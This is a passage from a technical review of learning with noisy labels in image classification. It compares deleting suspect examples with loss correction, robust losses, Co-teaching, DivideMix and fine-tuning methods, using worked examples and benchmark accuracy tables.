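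George and colleagues run a similar benchmark on text and tabular data. They compare uniform noise with errors from hand-written labeling rules, such as an expert's rules for recognizing fraud. They also compare tuning the procedure on clean or noisy validation labels, and deleting or relabeling flagged examples.

### Choices that flatter a result

A detector that is given the noise rate doesn't have to choose a cutoff from the data, which is one of the hardest parts of filtering. Pickler and colleagues give every detector the correct number of label errors, which is fair for comparing rankings but makes the task easier than it is in practice. The AUM filter's results at 40% pair-flip noise show how badly filtering can go when the cutoff has to come from the data. Pleiss and colleagues left Co-teaching, a competing method, out of their pair-flip comparison because it needs an estimate of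 the noise rate.

Clean data can also help a method indirectly if it is used to choose settings or the epoch to report. In their tests with artificial noise, Pickler and colleagues tuned their networks with clean labels before tuning them with noisy ones. Picking the epoch can change accuracy more than the improvement under study does. Jia, Li and colleagues trained DivideMix, a noise-robust method, on CUB-200 with 20% symmetric noise, and it reached 76.0% accuracy at its best epoch and 73.9% at its last. Correcting the most suspicious 10% of the labels before training raised these figures to 76.8% and 75.0%. Reporting the best epoch instead of the last therefore added about 2 points, while correcting the labels added about 1.

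Ordinary training on all the noisy labels is a weak baseline, because almost any interference with memorization beats it. Pleiss and colleagues tried giving every image a random weight, redrawn at each epoch. Although the weights didn't depend on the labels, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise from 56.7% to 77.2%. A filter needs to beat random weighting by a clear margin before its gains can be attributed to detecting mislabeled images.

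Better detection doesn't always give a better classifier either. Jia, Li and colleagues' detector ranked wrong labels better than the AUM, but after retraining on CIFAR-100, it gave a better classifier at 20% and 60% symmetric noise and a worse one at 40% and 80%. Yu and colleagues report a more striking case for the two versions of SimiFeat on CIFAR-100 at 60% symmetric noise. The shares in the table are calculated from their precision and recall.

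| | Vote | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Right labels kept | 89% | 38% |
| Wrong labels kept | 46% | 1% |
| Share of kept labels that are wrong | 43% | 3% |
| Accuracy after retraining | 37.4% | 33.9% |

The vote's F1 is lower than the 0.75 that flagging every label would score at this noise rate. The vote still gave the more accurate classifier, apparently because it kept more than twice as many correctly labeled images. The same reversal occurred with a smaller and a larger network.

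## How do methods that handle noise during training work?

Unlike a filter, noise-robust training doesn't permanently delete images. Some methods model how labeling errors occur, and some use a loss that gives a smaller penalty than usual when the network's prediction differs from the label. Others repeatedly re-estimate which labels are correct during training, and a few keep using an image after discarding its label.

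### Correcting the loss for known confusions

Suppose 40% of cats have the label "dog", 10% of dogs have the label "cat", and all trucks have the right label. The noise transition matrix $T$ records these rates. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an image of true class $i$ has the label $j$. With the classes in the order cat, dog, truck,

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

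Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, use this matrix in a method called forward correction. The network outputs a probability $\hat p_i$ for each true class as usual. The method then works out how probable each given label is. If errors depend only on the true class, the probability of label $j$ is

$$q_j = \sum_i \hat p_i\, T_{ij},$$

and the corrected loss is $-\ln q_j$ for the label that the image actually has. The table shows the effect for an image that the network considers 90% likely to be a cat.

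| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class, $\hat p$ | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Probability of the given label, $q$ | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary loss if this is the label | 0.11 | 2.53 | 3.91 |
| Corrected loss if this is the label | 0.60 | 0.84 | 3.91 |

The loss for the label "dog" is now 0.84 instead of 2.53, because many cat images have that label. The loss for "truck" does not change, because cat images never have that label.

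For example, in a large group of similar cat images, 60% might be labeled "cat" and 40% "dog". Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted label probabilities match these shares, so without correction the network learns to output 60% cat and 40% dog. With correction, $q$ has to be (0.6, 0.4, 0). The only $\hat p$ that produces this $q$ is (1, 0, 0), so the network learns the correct answer, 100% cat.

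This works even if most cats are labeled "dog", as long as $T$ has an inverse. If 60% of cats are labeled "dog" and 60% of dogs "cat", an ordinary network learns to swap the two names, while one trained with the corrected loss learns the correct names. At 50%, both classes have the same mix of labels, so $T$ has no inverse and the labels can't be used to tell the classes apart. Patrini and colleagues prove in general that, when $T$ is invertible, the corrected loss on noisy data has the same minimizer as the ordinary loss on clean data.

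They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 60% of the labels wrong in five of the ten classes, including cats and dogs. Ordinary training reached 53.6% accuracy, and forward correction with the true matrix reached 87.6%, close to the 90.1% of ordinary training on clean labels. Backward correction, which multiplies the losses by the inverse of $T$, usually did worse.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, but a real network has a finite training set, which it can memorize. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, point out that memorizing wrong labels still lowers the corrected loss. For a cat labeled "dog" in the example above, the loss is 0.92 if the network is certain of "cat" and 0.11 if it is certain of "dog". The gap would be larger without the correction. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, knowing the exact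 matrix raised accuracy only from 74.1% to 79.1%. On CIFAR-100 with 40% pair-flip noise, it raised accuracy much more, from 42.7% to 70.8%.

### Where the matrix comes from

In practice $T$ is unknown. Patrini and colleagues estimate it from the noisy data alone. They train an ordinary network, find an image for each class that the network assigns to that class with very high probability, and use the network's output for that image as the class's row of $T$. If the most cat-like image gets 62% for "cat", 37% for "dog" and 1% for "truck", these numbers become the cat row. The method requires that every class have an image that certainly belongs to it, and that the network predict the noisy labels with accurate probabilities.

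When 60% of the images in each CIFAR-100 class were mislabeled as a similar class, accuracy was 68.4% with the true matrix and 15.9% with the estimated one. Patrini and colleagues suspect each class had too few images. Another problem is that 60% of beavers were labeled "dolphin" but only 40% of dolphins had that label, so the image with the highest probability of the label "dolphin" was probably a beaver.

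The estimate can also fail below 50% noise. In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) ran forward correction on MNIST with 45% pair-flip noise and got 0.24% accuracy. Guessing would give 10%, so the network had presumably learned to distinguish the digits but mislabeled almost all of them.

Gold Loss Correction avoids this by using trusted labels to find the rows. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, describe these steps:

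1. Train a network on the noisy labels.
2. Apply it to the trusted images. For each true class, average the predicted probabilities over all trusted images of that class. The result is that class's row of $T$.
3. Train a new network on everything, with the forward correction for noisy images and the ordinary loss for trusted ones.

Suppose there are three trusted cats, and the first network gives them these probabilities for the labels "cat", "dog" and "truck":

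| Trusted cat | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Average, used as the cat row | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

Counting only the top predictions would remove the noise from the estimate, because all three are "cat" and the row would be (1, 0, 0). Hendrycks and colleagues also tested that version. On average it did worse on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and about equally well on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

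In a test of Gold Loss Correction on CIFAR-100, 5% of the training images, about 25 per class, had trusted labels. Between 0 and 100% of each class's other labels were changed to one different class. The error rate, roughly averaged over these noise rates, was 27.1% with Gold Loss Correction, 61.6% with Patrini and colleagues' estimate of how often each class is mislabeled as another, and 62.1% with no correction. Using the true matrix of these mislabeling rates would have lowered the 27.1% by only about one point, so about 25 trusted images per class were enough to estimate it well.

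A single matrix helps less when errors depend on the image. Hendrycks and colleagues also labeled CIFAR-10 with a weak classifier that was right only 40% of the time. With 1% of the images trusted, the correction lowered the error rate from 28.3% to 26.9%. With 10% trusted, the error rate fell from 25.9% to 19.2%, though some of that gain may come from training on the trusted labels directly.

### Losses that limit the effect of a wrong label

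A robust loss doesn't need a matrix. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its total over all $K$ possible labels is a constant $C$, whatever the network outputs. The mean absolute error, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, is symmetric. For a given label $y$ it equals $2 - 2\hat p_y$, and since the probabilities sum to 1, the total over all labels is always $2K-2$.

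Suppose symmetric noise replaces the true label with one of the other classes at rate $\eta$. If $L$ is the loss for an image's true label, the losses for all the other labels add up to $C - L$. The expected loss for the noisy label is therefore

$$(1-\eta)L + \frac{\eta}{K-1}(C-L) = \frac{\eta\, C}{K-1} + \left(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right)L.$$

With ten classes and 60% noise, this is $1.2 + L/3$. Noise shrinks the loss to a third and adds a constant, and neither changes which network has the lowest loss. This holds as long as the noise rate is below $(K-1)/K$, which is 90% for ten classes.

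Cross-entropy lacks this property because its total grows without limit as a network becomes certain. If a network gives an image of a cat a 99% probability of being a cat and splits the rest evenly over nine other classes, the cross-entropy loss for a wrong label is 6.8, while the mean absolute error is never more than 2.

The guarantee is weaker for noise that varies by class. It requires that the right label be the most common one in every class and that some network be able to fit the clean data perfectly. Like the theorem about forward correction, it concerns the expected loss over unlimited data, so a network can still lower its mean absolute error on a finite training set by memorizing wrong labels.

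Ghosh and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with two losses, mean absolute error and cross-entropy. On clean labels, both gave 78.1% accuracy. At 60% noise, mean absolute error gave 53.3% and cross-entropy gave 30.8%.

Networks train poorly with the mean absolute error loss on harder data. When Zhang and Sabuncu used it on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, accuracy never rose above 38.3% in 2,000 epochs, whereas cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven epochs.

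The gradients explain why the mean absolute error is robust to label noise but slow to train. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the score of an example's given class has size $1-\hat p_y$. Under the mean absolute error (divided by two, which doesn't move its minimum), the size is $\hat p_y(1-\hat p_y)$. If the network gives a cat labeled "dog" a dog probability of 1%, the gradient has size 0.0099 instead of 0.99, so the wrong label does little harm. But a network with 100 classes starts out giving every label a probability of about 1%, so the gradients from correct labels are just as small and the network barely learns at first.

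Zhang and Sabuncu's generalized cross-entropy is a compromise:

$$L_q = \frac{1-\hat p_y^{\,q}}{q}.$$

Generalized cross-entropy loss approaches cross-entropy as $q$ goes to 0 and equals half the mean absolute error at $q = 1$. Its gradient with respect to the labeled class's logit has magnitude $\hat p_y^{\,q}(1-\hat p_y)$, where $\hat p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the given label. "Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels" uses $q = 0.7$.

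| Probability of the given label | Cross-entropy | Generalized, $q = 0.7$ | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.09 |

At 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, generalized cross-entropy reached 53.2% accuracy, compared with 37.4% for cross-entropy and 7.7% for the mean absolute error. But on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise that confused similar classes, it reached 76.7%, below cross-entropy's 80.1%. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that networks may become confident in wrong labels when the confused classes look alike, in which case a loss that relies on confident predictions cannot help.

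They also tested a truncated version, which is close to filtering. After first training on all the images, it ignores those whose given label has a probability below 50%, and it updates this selection every ten epochs. This raised the result from 76.7% to 82.3%.

### A symmetrized loss from 2026

Other researchers have looked for symmetric losses that are easier to train with. In 2020, Ma and colleagues divided a loss by its total over all labels, so that the new total is always 1. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) explains that if a network learns too little with a robust loss, that loss can also be combined with another, such as cross-entropy.

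Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, published in June, subtract instead of dividing. From the loss for the given label they take away the average loss over all labels, so the total is always zero. Applied to cross-entropy, this leaves a very simple loss, called the multi-class unhinged loss:

$$-z_y + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k.$$

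The loss is the average score minus the score of the given class. For the photograph scored 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for eight other classes, the average is 0.5. The loss is −2.5 for the label "cat", −1.5 for "dog" and 0.5 for each of the others, and these ten losses add up to zero.

Under this loss, the gradient with respect to the score of an example's given class always has size $1 - 1/K$, however well the network already fits the example. Under cross-entropy, this gradient shrinks as the network learns the correctly labeled examples, so wrong labels come to dominate training. With this loss, correctly labeled examples keep their full influence, so they continue to outweigh the mislabeled ones if they are the majority. The drawback is that a network could lower the loss indefinitely by making its scores larger. Lemire Paquin and colleagues prevent this by rescaling each image's vector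 of scores to a fixed length.

They then combine the unhinged loss with the mean absolute error. The best combination overall, α-MAE, has a setting α that controls how much of each it uses. The table shows CIFAR-100 accuracy in percent. The human labels are from CIFAR-100N, the counterpart of CIFAR-10N. ANL-CE is a robust loss from 2023.

| Loss | Clean labels | 40% symmetric | 60% symmetric | 40% asymmetric | Human labels |
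|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.3 | 47.8 | 29.0 | 45.5 | – |
| Mean absolute error | 16.7 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 5.6 | – |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 61.4 | 56.4 | 46.3 | 40.2 | – |
| ANL-CE | 70.7 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 45.4 | 56.4 |
| Unhinged | 74.7 | 59.9 | 44.5 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| α-MAE | 74.0 | 65.9 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 59.4 |

α-MAE fixes the slow learning of the mean absolute error and gives the best results here on symmetric noise and human labels. It loses about 3 points to cross-entropy on clean labels, and it doesn't help at 40% asymmetric noise.

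That last result depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Lemire Paquin and colleagues repeated the test, this time keeping the learning rate constant until near the end and then cutting it by a factor of ten, instead of lowering it gradually. At 40% asymmetric noise, α-MAE rose from 42.0% to 65.0%, while cross-entropy rose only from 45.5% to 49.1%. Changing the schedule made more difference than choosing among most of the losses, which is a reason to be careful with small differences in such tables.

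### Training on the examples with small losses

Networks learn real patterns before they memorize, so early in training, mislabeled examples tend to have larger losses than correctly labeled ones. Co-teaching, the method of Han and colleagues, uses this to select examples. It trains two networks of the same design from different random starting weights. For each batch of, for example, 128 images, the procedure is:

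1. Each network computes its loss on every image in the batch.
2. Each network selects the images with the smallest losses.
3. Each network updates its weights on the images that the other one selected.

The method lowers the share of images it selects from nearly 100% to $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the noise rate, over the first ten epochs and then keeps it there. At 45% noise, the share is 95.5% in the first epoch, 77.5% in the fifth and 55% from the tenth on. At the start, the losses contain little information, so discarding images would be almost random. The method has to exclude suspicious labels before the network begins to memorize them.

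Co-teaching uses two networks because a single network that picks its own training examples reinforces its own mistakes. Once it has partly fitted a cat labeled "dog", the loss on that image is small, so it selects the image again and fits it better. A second network with different starting weights will have made somewhat different mistakes, and may still have a large loss on that image. On MNIST with 45% pair-flip noise, Co-teaching reached 87.6% accuracy. MentorNet, a similar method in which one network selects its own small-loss examples, reached 80.9%, and ordinary training reached 56.5%.

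Selection sometimes does worse than correction. At 20% symmetric noise on MNIST, forward correction with an estimated matrix had 98.8% accuracy and Co-teaching had 97.3%. Co-teaching ignores a fifth of every batch at that noise rate, and some of the ignored images are probably correctly labeled digits in unusual handwriting. But an image that it skips in one epoch can return in the next.

### DivideMix, one epoch at a time

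A mislabeled image of a cat is still a useful image of a cat. Co-teaching wastes it, but DivideMix removes only the label. It then trains on the image with techniques from semi-supervised learning, the field that deals with datasets in which only some images have labels. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, also train two networks, A and B. Both start with a warm-up on all the labels, 10 epochs for CIFAR-10 and 30 for CIFAR-100. In each later epoch, network B trains as follows while A stays fixed:

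1. Compute A's loss on every training image and fit a mixture of two Gaussians to the losses. Each image gets a probability $w$ of belonging to the low-loss group.
2. Divide the images. Those with $w$ of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the others lose them.
3. For each labeled image, average B's predictions over two randomly altered copies. The new label is $w$ times the given label plus $1-w$ times this average.
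4. For each unlabeled image, average the predictions of both networks over two altered copies. This average becomes its label.
5. Sharpen all the new labels by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1.
6. Blend each image with another one chosen at random from the labeled and unlabeled images, and blend their labels in the same proportion. The image itself always makes up at least half of the blend.
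7. Update B on the blended images, with cross-entropy for those that come mainly from labeled images and the squared error for the rest. An extra term discourages the network from putting everything in one class.

A then trains in the same way, using a division based on B's losses.

Suppose a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog" and has a $w$ of 0.1, so the method discards its label. The two networks' average prediction is 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% truck, which sharpening turns into a new label of 91% cat, 7% dog and 2% truck. If step 6 blends the photograph with one of a truck in the proportion 70 to 30, the network trains on an image that is 70% cat and 30% truck, with the two labels blended in the same proportion.

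Suppose the same image has a $w$ of 0.6 and keeps its label. B's prediction is 90% cat and 10% dog. The refined label is 64% dog and 36% cat, and sharpening raises dog to 76%. Step 3 can soften a wrong label but never overturn it, because the given label always keeps at least half of the weight. Softening still helps, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise fell from 92.1% to 86.3% without it.

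Asymmetric noise also causes a problem during warm-up, because the networks fit the wrong labels quickly and become overconfident. Nearly all losses are then close to zero, so the mixture model cannot use them to separate correctly labeled images from mislabeled ones. Li and colleagues add a penalty for overconfident predictions, which spreads the losses out again.

The next table compares percent accuracy averaged over the last ten epochs. Random relabeling in these tests could assign an image its true class. Mixup is ordinary training with blended images and labels, and it doesn't try to find wrong labels.

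| | CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 82.7 | 57.9 | 37.3 |
| Mixup | 92.3 | 77.6 | 46.6 |
| DivideMix, one network at test time | 95.0 | 93.7 | 72.1 |
| DivideMix | 95.7 | 94.4 | 74.2 |

At 20% noise, blending alone accounts for most of the improvement over cross-entropy, but at 50%, finding and replacing wrong labels matters much more. About 2 points of the improvement on CIFAR-100 come from averaging two networks' predictions at test time, which would help most methods.

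The suspicious images also contribute less in some settings than the description suggests. Li and colleagues use a small validation set to choose the weight of the squared-error term for each noise level. They set that weight to zero for CIFAR-10 at 20% symmetric and 40% asymmetric noise, and for the real errors in Clothing1M and WebVision. The images without labels then affect training mainly by being blended with the labeled ones.

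Improving the loss alone still makes it hard to match DivideMix. On CIFAR-100, with symmetric noise that excludes the true class, DivideMix reached 75.2% accuracy at 40% noise and 72.0% at 60%. α-MAE, a loss published six years later, reached 65.9% and 56.4% with a deeper network. The two papers trained their networks differently, but the gap is large.

### Holding on to early predictions

Early-learning regularization, from Liu and colleagues' paper on why networks fit correct labels first, keeps all the examples and labels. It stores a running average of the network's past predictions for each image. *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) describes an added loss term that penalizes outputs that move too far from this average. The term measures agreement by the inner product of the two lists of probabilities.

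Suppose the average prediction for an image of a cat labeled "dog" is 90% cat and 10% dog. If the network still makes that prediction, the inner product is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it has begun to memorize the label and predicts 20% cat and 80% dog, the inner product is 0.26, and the added term pulls the prediction back toward "cat".

The average isn't enough without the added term. When Liu and colleagues computed the averages but trained with plain cross-entropy, the averages eventually followed the wrong labels. The method also depends on correct early predictions. If the network classifies a curled-up cat as a dog from the start, the added term reinforces that mistake.

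### Starting from a pretrained network

All these methods can also start from a pretrained network, which raises the question of how much of it to retrain. Training only a new final layer leaves the features intact, but the features may not suit the new classes. Training everything adapts the features, but wrong labels can damage them. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness under Noisy Labels*, found that the better choice depends on the noise rate, which the user usually doesn't know. Their method, TURN, therefore does both:

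1. Freeze the pretrained network, compute the features of all images once, and train a new final layer on them for 20 epochs with generalized cross-entropy.
2. Compute the loss of every image. Within each given class, fit a mixture of two Gaussians and keep the images that have a probability above 0.6 of belonging to the low-loss group.
3. Draw the same number of kept images from every class, as many as the smallest class has.
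4. Train the whole network on these images for one epoch with cross-entropy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for four epochs in all.

TURN resembles a filter because it removes images with suspect labels before each epoch, but it repeats the selection each time with a better network. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise. ViT-B/16 is a transformer pretrained on labeled images.

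| Network and noise rate | Whole network, cross-entropy | Final layer, cross-entropy | Final layer, generalized | TURN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, 60% | 88.5 | 81.2 | 83.2 | 90.6 |
| ViT-B/16, 90% | 62.3 | 64.2 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| CLIP, 60% | 80.2 | 74.2 | 79.7 | 84.1 |
| CLIP, 90% | 26.8 | 52.2 | 65.5 | 72.6 |

Retraining all of CLIP works better than training only its final layer at 60% noise, but at 90% noise it gives about half the accuracy. Much of TURN's advantage at 90% noise comes from its first step, training the final layer with generalized cross-entropy, which alone gets within 3 to 7 points of the full method.

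Both stages are necessary at this noise rate. In a separate test with ViT-B/16, accuracy was 83.3% with the full method, 45.5% without the first step and 45.9% without cleaning. Selecting the images once instead of repeatedly lowered accuracy only slightly, to 83.0%. With CLIP, the same change lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 60.8%.

TURN also beat DivideMix in every test, but the comparison favors TURN because Ahn and colleagues trained only the final layer when using DivideMix, to save computing time. On the real errors in Clothing1M, the gains were small. With ViT-B/16, TURN reached 70.3% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training of the whole network.

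Generalized cross-entropy was a risky default when training the whole network. At 40% instance-dependent noise, its accuracy was about 1% with all six pretrained networks, no better than guessing, while ordinary cross-entropy reached between 51% and 73%. Early-learning regularization was safer with ViT-B/16, raising accuracy from 64.4% to 83.3%.

### What the methods need and what they cost

Ahn and colleagues timed several methods on CIFAR-100, training from scratch at 60% symmetric noise. Ordinary training took 109 minutes, and the table gives the other measured times as multiples of this time. The entries marked "about" are estimates based on the number of networks each method trains.

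| Method | What it needs besides noisy labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward correction | The matrix $T$, or a sure example of every class to estimate it | About 2 if it has to estimate $T$ |
| Gold Loss Correction | Trusted images of every class | About 2 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | A value for $q$ | 1.02 |
| Co-teaching | The noise rate | About 2 |
| DivideMix | A small validation set to choose one weight | 5.3 |
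| Early-learning regularization | Settings for the average and the added term | 1.1 |
| TURN | A suitable pretrained network | A few epochs |

DivideMix takes a lot of computation because it trains two networks and computes predictions for several altered copies of each image. UNICON, a later method of the same type, takes 6.2 times as long as ordinary training. TURN took about an eighth of UNICON's time when both started from a pretrained network.

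The information a method requires about the noise can matter more than its running time. $T$ has only 196 entries for the 14 classes of Clothing1M, but a million for ImageNet, where most pairs of classes would have too few examples for a reliable estimate. Co-teaching requires only the noise rate, but errors in it hurt training. If 40% of labels are wrong and the user enters 20%, Co-teaching trains on 80% of each batch, and at least a quarter of those labels are wrong. If 20% are wrong and the user enters 40%, it skips at least a quarter of the correct labels in every epoch.

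## Which approach gives the more accurate model, and why?

When a network trains from scratch on heavily mislabeled data, the best noise-robust methods produce clearly more accurate models than deletion. With a pretrained network, deletion can get close to the accuracy of training on clean labels at moderate noise rates, which leaves little for noise-robust training to improve. But few of the experiments described so far compare the two approaches directly, and results from separate papers often differ for reasons unrelated to label noise.

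### Deep k-NN against loss correction

Bahri and colleagues ran their filter and several alternatives on the same data with the same networks. They set aside 5, 10 or 20% of each training set as trusted and corrupted the labels of the rest at 11 noise rates from 0 to 100%. The alternatives included Gold Loss Correction, which uses the trusted images, and forward correction, which doesn't.

The reported summary measure is the area under the curve of test error against noise rate. On CIFAR-10 with 5% trusted data and random label errors, it is 5.03 for deep k-NN and 5.43 for Gold Loss Correction. One method's area reaches 10.8, so the areas seem to be sums of the test errors at the 11 noise rates, and dividing by 11 gives an average error rate. The table shows these averages in percent, with 5% trusted data.

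| Method | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted images only | 17.1 | 32.0 | 63.6 | 92.9 |
| All images, ordinary training | 23.1 | 45.0 | 61.3 | 84.5 |
| Forward correction | 25.1 | 45.8 | 61.3 | 98.2 |
| Gold Loss Correction | 14.5 | 18.1 | 49.4 | 87.2 |
| Deep k-NN filter | 14.2 | 14.7 | 45.7 | 87.0 |
| Neighbor vote at test time | 23.0 | 42.2 | 57.6 | 83.4 |

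The filter has the lowest error on three of the four datasets. On CIFAR-10, its error is 3.6 points lower than Gold Loss Correction's with 5% trusted data and 4.9 points lower with 20%. The full comparison covers 11 datasets and three amounts of trusted data. In 27 of the 33 combinations, none of the other trained networks beat the filter.

Three of the six exceptions are on CIFAR-100, where ordinary training on all the images gave higher accuracy than deleting any of them. The network in the last row of the table also trained on all the images, but it classifies each test image by a vote among the training images with the closest logits. It had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100. A neighbor vote therefore helped classify new images there, even though deleting training images by a similar vote lowered accuracy.

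The averages weight extreme noise heavily, since six of the 11 noise rates are 50% or more. The networks were also weak. Trained only on 10,000 trusted CIFAR-10 images, Bahri and colleagues' small ResNet-20 classified about 50% of test images correctly. BHN's scorer, a ResNet-18 apparently trained on the same number of clean images, reached 87%. The ranking of the methods might change with better training.

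When each class was confused with one fixed other class, the filter did worse than the competing methods on CIFAR-10. One reason is that a neighbor vote fails more often when the wrong labels agree. Another is that deleting a flagged image discards the information in its label. If only cats are mislabeled as dogs, for example, an image labeled "dog" must show a cat or a dog, and loss correction uses this.

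Bahri and colleagues also ran tests without trusted data. The filter matched or beat every competitor on MNIST, but on CIFAR-100 a robust generative classifier did substantially better than most methods, including the filter. That classifier takes a network already trained on the noisy labels and models each class's features as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, so it doesn't need to remove any images before training.

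### Results from separate papers

The next table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise, except for DivideMix's CIFAR-10 result, which uses a nominal rate of 50%. Only 45% of the labels are wrong in that case, because a randomly drawn label can be the true class. "Pretrained" means that the final network started from weights learned on other labeled images.

| Method | Approach | Final network | Trusted labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
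|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimiFeat | Deletion | From scratch | None | 77.1 | 37.4 |
| BHN | Deletion | From scratch | 20,000 | 86.3 | 46.2 |
| Area under the margin | Deletion | From scratch | None | 82.1 | – |
| Generalized cross-entropy | Robust loss | From scratch | None | – | 53.2 |
| α-MAE | Robust loss | From scratch | None | – | 56.4 |
| DivideMix | Drops labels, keeps images | From scratch | A few, to set one weight | 94.4 | 72.0 |
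| Confident learning | Deletion | Pretrained ViT-S | None | 94.0 | 83.2 |
| Label-swap audit | Deletion | Pretrained ViT-S | None | 94.7 | 86.9 |
| TURN | Repeated selection | Pretrained ViT-B/16 | None | – | 90.6 |

Only two pairs of rows each come from a single experiment. Yu and colleagues ran SimiFeat and BHN on the same 30,000 noisy images with the same final network, though only BHN had trusted labels. Li and colleagues used the same network and training procedure for the confident learning and label-swap results.

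Small differences between the other rows don't reliably show which method is better. Lemire Paquin and colleagues ran generalized cross-entropy at this noise rate and got 46.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, 7 points below the result Zhang and Sabuncu had published for the same loss.

DivideMix's 26-point lead over BHN on CIFAR-100 is too large to dismiss in this way. DivideMix's noisy set was larger and contained about 20,000 correctly labeled images, compared with 12,000 in BHN's. But BHN also had 20,000 clean images, which it used only for filtering. The starting weights matter even more than the choice between these two methods. Both deletion methods that used a pretrained network beat DivideMix on CIFAR-100 by more than 10 points.

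The two approaches are closer in accuracy on Clothing1M, where about 38% of the labels are wrong. In the next table, most of the results for methods that don't use trusted labels come from a comparison by Zhu and colleagues, who quote several of them from other papers. "HOC" in the table means training with a loss corrected using the HOC estimator's confusion rates.

| Method | Trusted labels | Accuracy |
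|---|---|---|
| Generalized cross-entropy | None | 69.8% |
| Ordinary training | None | 70.3% |
| SimiFeat, ImageNet features | None | 72.4% |
| CORES | None | 73.2% |
| Generalized cross-entropy after SimCLR | None | 73.4% |
| HOC | None | 73.4% |
| SimiFeat, features after one epoch on the noisy labels | None | 73.6% |
| CleanNet, deletion | Yes-or-no checks | 74.2% |
| CleanNet, weighting | Yes-or-no checks | 74.7% |
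| Ordinary training on clean images only | About 50,000 | 75.2% |
| BHN | About 62,000 | 75.5% |

Without trusted labels, the best filter and the best noise-robust methods in the table are within 0.3 points of each other. SimiFeat's best version kept 767,000 of the million images. If 380,000 labels were wrong, at least 147,000 of the kept images (19%) were still mislabeled. The version with CLIP features kept 700,000 images and reached about 72.5% accuracy, so stricter filtering did not always help.

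SimiFeat's figures are from the epoch with the best test accuracy, which favors ordinary training over filtering. At the last epoch, ordinary training falls to 69.5% and SimiFeat's best version to 73.4%. Filtering then adds 3.9 points instead of 3.3, presumably because the filtered data contain fewer wrong labels to memorize.

Yu and colleagues compared BHN with the 72.4% version of SimiFeat, which it beat by 3.1 points. BHN's lead over the 73.6% version is only 1.9 points, and it needed about 62,000 clean labels to get it. Lee and colleagues' results showed that, with that many clean labels, training on the noisy images and then continuing on the clean labels gives a more accurate model.

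### What deletion throws away

In BHN's CIFAR-10 run at 60% noise, 18,000 of the 30,000 noisy images have wrong labels. BHN finds 95.9% of these, and 3.8% of the images it flags are correctly labeled.

| | Label right | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 682 | 17,262 | 17,944 |
| Kept | 11,318 | 738 | 12,056 |
| Total | 12,000 | 18,000 | 30,000 |

The final network trains on 12,056 images, 6% of them mislabeled. Only 682 of the images BHN deletes are correctly labeled. It also loses 17,262 photographs with wrong labels, and better detection can't reduce that loss, because a perfect filter would delete all 18,000 mislabeled photographs.

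DivideMix would drop these labels but keep the photographs. Suppose a network relabels all 17,944 deleted images and is right 86% of the time, the accuracy of BHN's final classifier. The training set would again have 30,000 images, about 26,800 of them correctly labeled, compared with 11,300 after deletion. The share of wrong labels would rise only from 6% to 11%. The new labels would be less useful than independent ones because the network will tend to repeat its own mistakes, but the images can still help.

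Losing correctly labeled images hurts more when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate, BHN leaves only about 114 correctly labeled images per class on average.

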